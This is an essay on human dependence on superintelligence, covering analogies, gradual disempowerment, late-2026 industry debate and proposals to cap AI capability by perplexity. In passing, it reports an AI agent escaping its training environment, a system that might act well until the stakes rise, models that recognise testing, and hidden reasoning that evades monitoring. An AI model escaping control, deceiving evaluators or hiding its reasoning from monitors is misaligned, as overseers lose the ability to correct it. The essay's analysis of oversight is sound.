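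A dog's life might not suit a person even if all three assumptions held. As far as anyone knows, a dog has no plans for its life that its owner could frustrate. A person might be healthy, safe and entertained but still resent having no say in where their town was built or what their children learned. Some people would accept this arrangement, especially if they are now poor or ill, but the contentment of dogs is weak evidence that humans would be content.

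### People build the machines

Dogs had no part in making their owners and could not breed them for kindness, whereas people design and train AI systems. People can choose what to reward in training, inspect a system before they release it, and decide not to build it at all.

This is the biggest weakness in the comparison, but none of the three powers guarantees a good owner. Selecting for one trait can bring others with it. Breeders who wanted pugs with flat faces also got pugs that struggle to breathe, and developers who rewarded language models for winning approval got models that were better at misleading people. Inspection is incomplete, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Outside inspectors may also be unable to publish important evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators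 internal access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

Not building a superintelligence works only if everyone who could build one declines. A company that stops alone may fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. OpenAI says it did this "at a real competitive cost".

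People are also doing less of the work of building AI, which weakens Shannon's reason for not fearing a takeover. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude was already writing more than 90% of the company's code in September and speeding up work on the next model. People still decide what to build, but each generation of AI does more to shape the next.

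People might not be protected even if every machine did what its builders asked and none seized power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed, and it would have less reason if its revenue came from taxes on AI companies instead. Leaders who resist replacing people with AI would lose out to those who don't, and companies that grew rich on AI could use their money to influence politics and culture.

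Butler's hope that machines would be kind rested on a similar need. But "only" is too strong, because societies also look after people whose work they don't need, such as those with severe disabilities, and a group can lose power without living worse. European aristocrats lost much of their influence during the industrial revolution, yet many of their descendants live more comfortably than they did. The aristocrats, however, kept their property and legal rights and could follow what the factory owners were doing. People who had lost their economic value and couldn't follow the decisions made about them would have much less to bargain with.

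### Mother and infant

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks people should use their power as builders to create an owner that cares about them. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that he knew of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. He doubted that people could keep a superintelligence submissive, because it would find ways round their controls. He wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became more powerful than they are. It would then not want to remove those instincts, just as most mothers wouldn't choose to stop loving their children.

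The comparison to a mother and baby improves on the dog comparison because it shows which motive would make dependence safe. A baby's cry gets its mother to respond even though the baby understands nothing about her. But Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build a maternal instinct into an AI. Evolution took millions of years to produce that instinct in mammals, and it sometimes fails.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford who spoke at the same conference, thought this framed the problem wrongly and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own proposal to build AI systems that can act only to achieve goals people give them, within fixed guardrails such as obedience to humans and empathy.

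Li's objection is serious. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but "control" overstates its influence, since it has no say in where the family lives and a loving mother will hold it down for an injection. Good mothers also prepare their children to manage without them, whereas a superintelligence that kept improving might leave humans permanently dependent on it. An obedient system would give people more say than a maternal one, but it would lack the protection Hinton wants, because it might also carry out a cruel or foolish order.

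### Why a patient trusts a doctor

People already rely on others whose reasons they can't follow. A patient who agrees to heart surgery may trust the surgeon on several grounds.

Trust based on comprehension comes from following an expert's explanation. Suppose a surgeon shows a patient a scan of her narrowed heart valve and explains why tablets won't widen it but an operation can. If she understands this well enough to see that the same operation wouldn't help a neighbour with an irregular heartbeat, her trust doesn't rest entirely on the surgeon's word.

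People can trust a mind based on its track record without understanding its reasons. Suppose a surgeon has done an operation 300 times without a death. If the true risk of death were 1%, the chance of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the next patient can be fairly confident that the risk is below 1%. The calculation assumes that her case resembles the earlier ones and that the surgeon operates on her in the same way.

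The patient also has reason to trust her surgeon because he could lose his licence, income and reputation if he were careless, and most surgeons would hate to harm someone anyway. Finally, she can ask for a second opinion, choose another hospital or refuse the operation.

With a far more capable mind, trust based on comprehension is the first kind to fail, at least for decisions nobody can follow. A track record is most reliable when a system makes many similar decisions and the results soon become visible. Millions of safe car journeys are good evidence that the next one will be safe, but they provide little evidence about a plan to redesign a country's pension system, which happens once and takes forty years to judge. A good track record also cannot rule out that a system will behave well only until the stakes are high enough. It would be bizarre for a surgeon to perform 300 careful operations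 in order to harm patient 301, but a system with long-term goals might have reason to act like that.

Incentives are effective only if people can detect bad work and impose a penalty that matters to the system. A superintelligence that needed nothing from people would have little to fear from them, so its motives would have to prevent the kind of bad work that licensing and lawsuits deter in doctors. Those motives come from training, and people would have to judge them through inspection, which is incomplete.

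The power to withdraw is valuable to the weaker party because using it doesn't require understanding the system. People could let a system run one hospital for a year and take back control if patients did badly. But this works only if they notice that something is wrong, they have an alternative ready, and the system cannot or will not stop them. Some decisions also can't be reversed partway through, as when a patient is already under anaesthetic. A second opinion from another superintelligence would help only if the two didn't share the same faults or cooperate against the people asking. People need much less trust of any kind where they can verify a result independently, as with a machine-checked proof.

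### When institutions can no longer say no

An institution can lose the ability to stop relying on an AI system without anyone deciding to give it up. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) argues that institutions already delegate judgement to systems whose reasoning they can't fully examine, and that this is a more immediate problem than superintelligence. A model that advises on military logistics or financial risk may be right so often that its users can't do without it. Park calls "indispensability without intelligibility" a dangerous bargain. When such a model makes a serious recommendation, someone has to be able to ask what it optimised, what evidence it left out and whether it answered the question people meant to ask.

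Understanding a machine's reasons matters even when the machine is accurate. Suppose a machine recommended prison sentences and had an excellent record of predicting who would reoffend. A judge who followed it without knowing its reasons could give the prisoner no reasons to dispute on appeal. Consent can justify giving patients treatment they don't understand, but a prisoner hasn't consented to the sentence.

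Park's main practical proposal is that AI systems should state the claims a decision depends on in a form that a program can check. He accepts that a valid proof can start from false premises or serve the wrong goal. He also describes attempts to formalise an OpenAI model's May 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. One automated attempt filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the software's checks but proved nothing. Another team succeeded only by assuming the two deepest results the disproof relied on. People need to know the subject to notice these problems.

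Those people take years to train, and Park worries that the United States will stop training them because machines can do the work. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026. Park is arguing for mathematics funding, so the solution unsurprisingly centres on mathematicians, and proofs would be little help in judging a prison sentence. But the argument applies to other professions too. If a city automates its waterworks and the last engineers who could run them by hand retire, the council can't switch the system off without cutting off the city's water.

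### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how far people should let AI decide for them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some of Anthropic's employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI could demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

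Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay he suggested one possible future economy in which AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans. But he also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

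Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that he wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes. It also reports that he accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he also criticised rival executives, saying they were repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

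The rivals included Alexandr Wang of Meta, who opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wanted people to keep "agency over the future". Musk had recently repeated that humans would become "like pet Labradors". Many people in the industry seem to expect something similar without wanting it. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls this a "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI company who didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI but thought it much better than everyone dying.

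Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful. A passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination, can see whether the car got there, and can take the bus next time. Nobody gives up authority over society by letting the car drive. His remark about safety-critical cases fits this kind of delegation well, but the economy in his essay fits it less well because the AI systems would decide what people deserve.

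But the effects of delegating individual tasks can add up. A country might let AI approve loans, assign hospital beds, set bail and draft regulations, with good reasons in each case and better results than the officials it replaced. Parliament would still be sovereign, but its members might not know why loans had become scarce in one region or what would happen if they overruled the system. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". Democratic processes offer people little protection if voters and their representatives don't understand what they are voting on.

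### Limiting the gap

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman reject the idea that a kind owner would be enough. Even if AI were perfectly aligned, they argue, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

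A limit needs a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested one eight days earlier, based on how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −log *p*. Averaging this over a long text gives the model's loss, and

perplexity = e^(average loss), using natural logarithms.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities appear mainly when models get better at prediction. He wants developers to agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to reading chains of thought.

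Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' perplexity hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity look lower. For example, if a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of one in sixteen, its perplexity on that word is 16. A model that splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4 but has predicted the word no better. Measuring loss per character would fix this.

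Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised deeper objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that loss measures a model only after the first stage of training, on text, and leaves out what it gains from the second, by trial and reward. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for several older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

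Kaplan's second objection is that developers could avoid the limit, while giving up almost nothing, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looked worse but the model stayed just as capable. The third objection is that limiting the first stage would encourage companies to do more of the second stage, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing AI that departs from what people intend. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports Kaplan's point that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods. Kaplan would also track models' overall ability after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

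The figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 are strong evidence against using loss alone, though Pachocki had proposed using it with other measurements. Loss may also reveal how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which overall ability doesn't. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that models with better perplexity can do more of this unwritten work, which makes them harder to monitor. If so, a limit on how low loss can go would partly limit the work models can hide, which matters more to human understanding than a high score does.

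Still, perplexity doesn't measure the distance between AI and people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than humans at predicting the next token, and nobody thought those models were beyond human understanding. It would be more direct to test whether people can find flaws planted in a system's plans, or apply its explanations to new cases, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's chess. A limit based on such a test could tighten when a model became harder to understand, even if it hadn't become more capable.

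Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman also leave open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it and what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on their post, calls their proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair until someone names a number and a penalty, and a limit would not constrain companies if they loosened it whenever they approached it. Amodei has proposed some of what is missing, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: evaluators who would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

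Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes making this decision through a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments. Its members would need experts to tell them what a given limit would prevent and how much it would delay new medicines. But they could say how much they were willing to depend on a superintelligence without having to follow its reasoning, and before anyone had built one.
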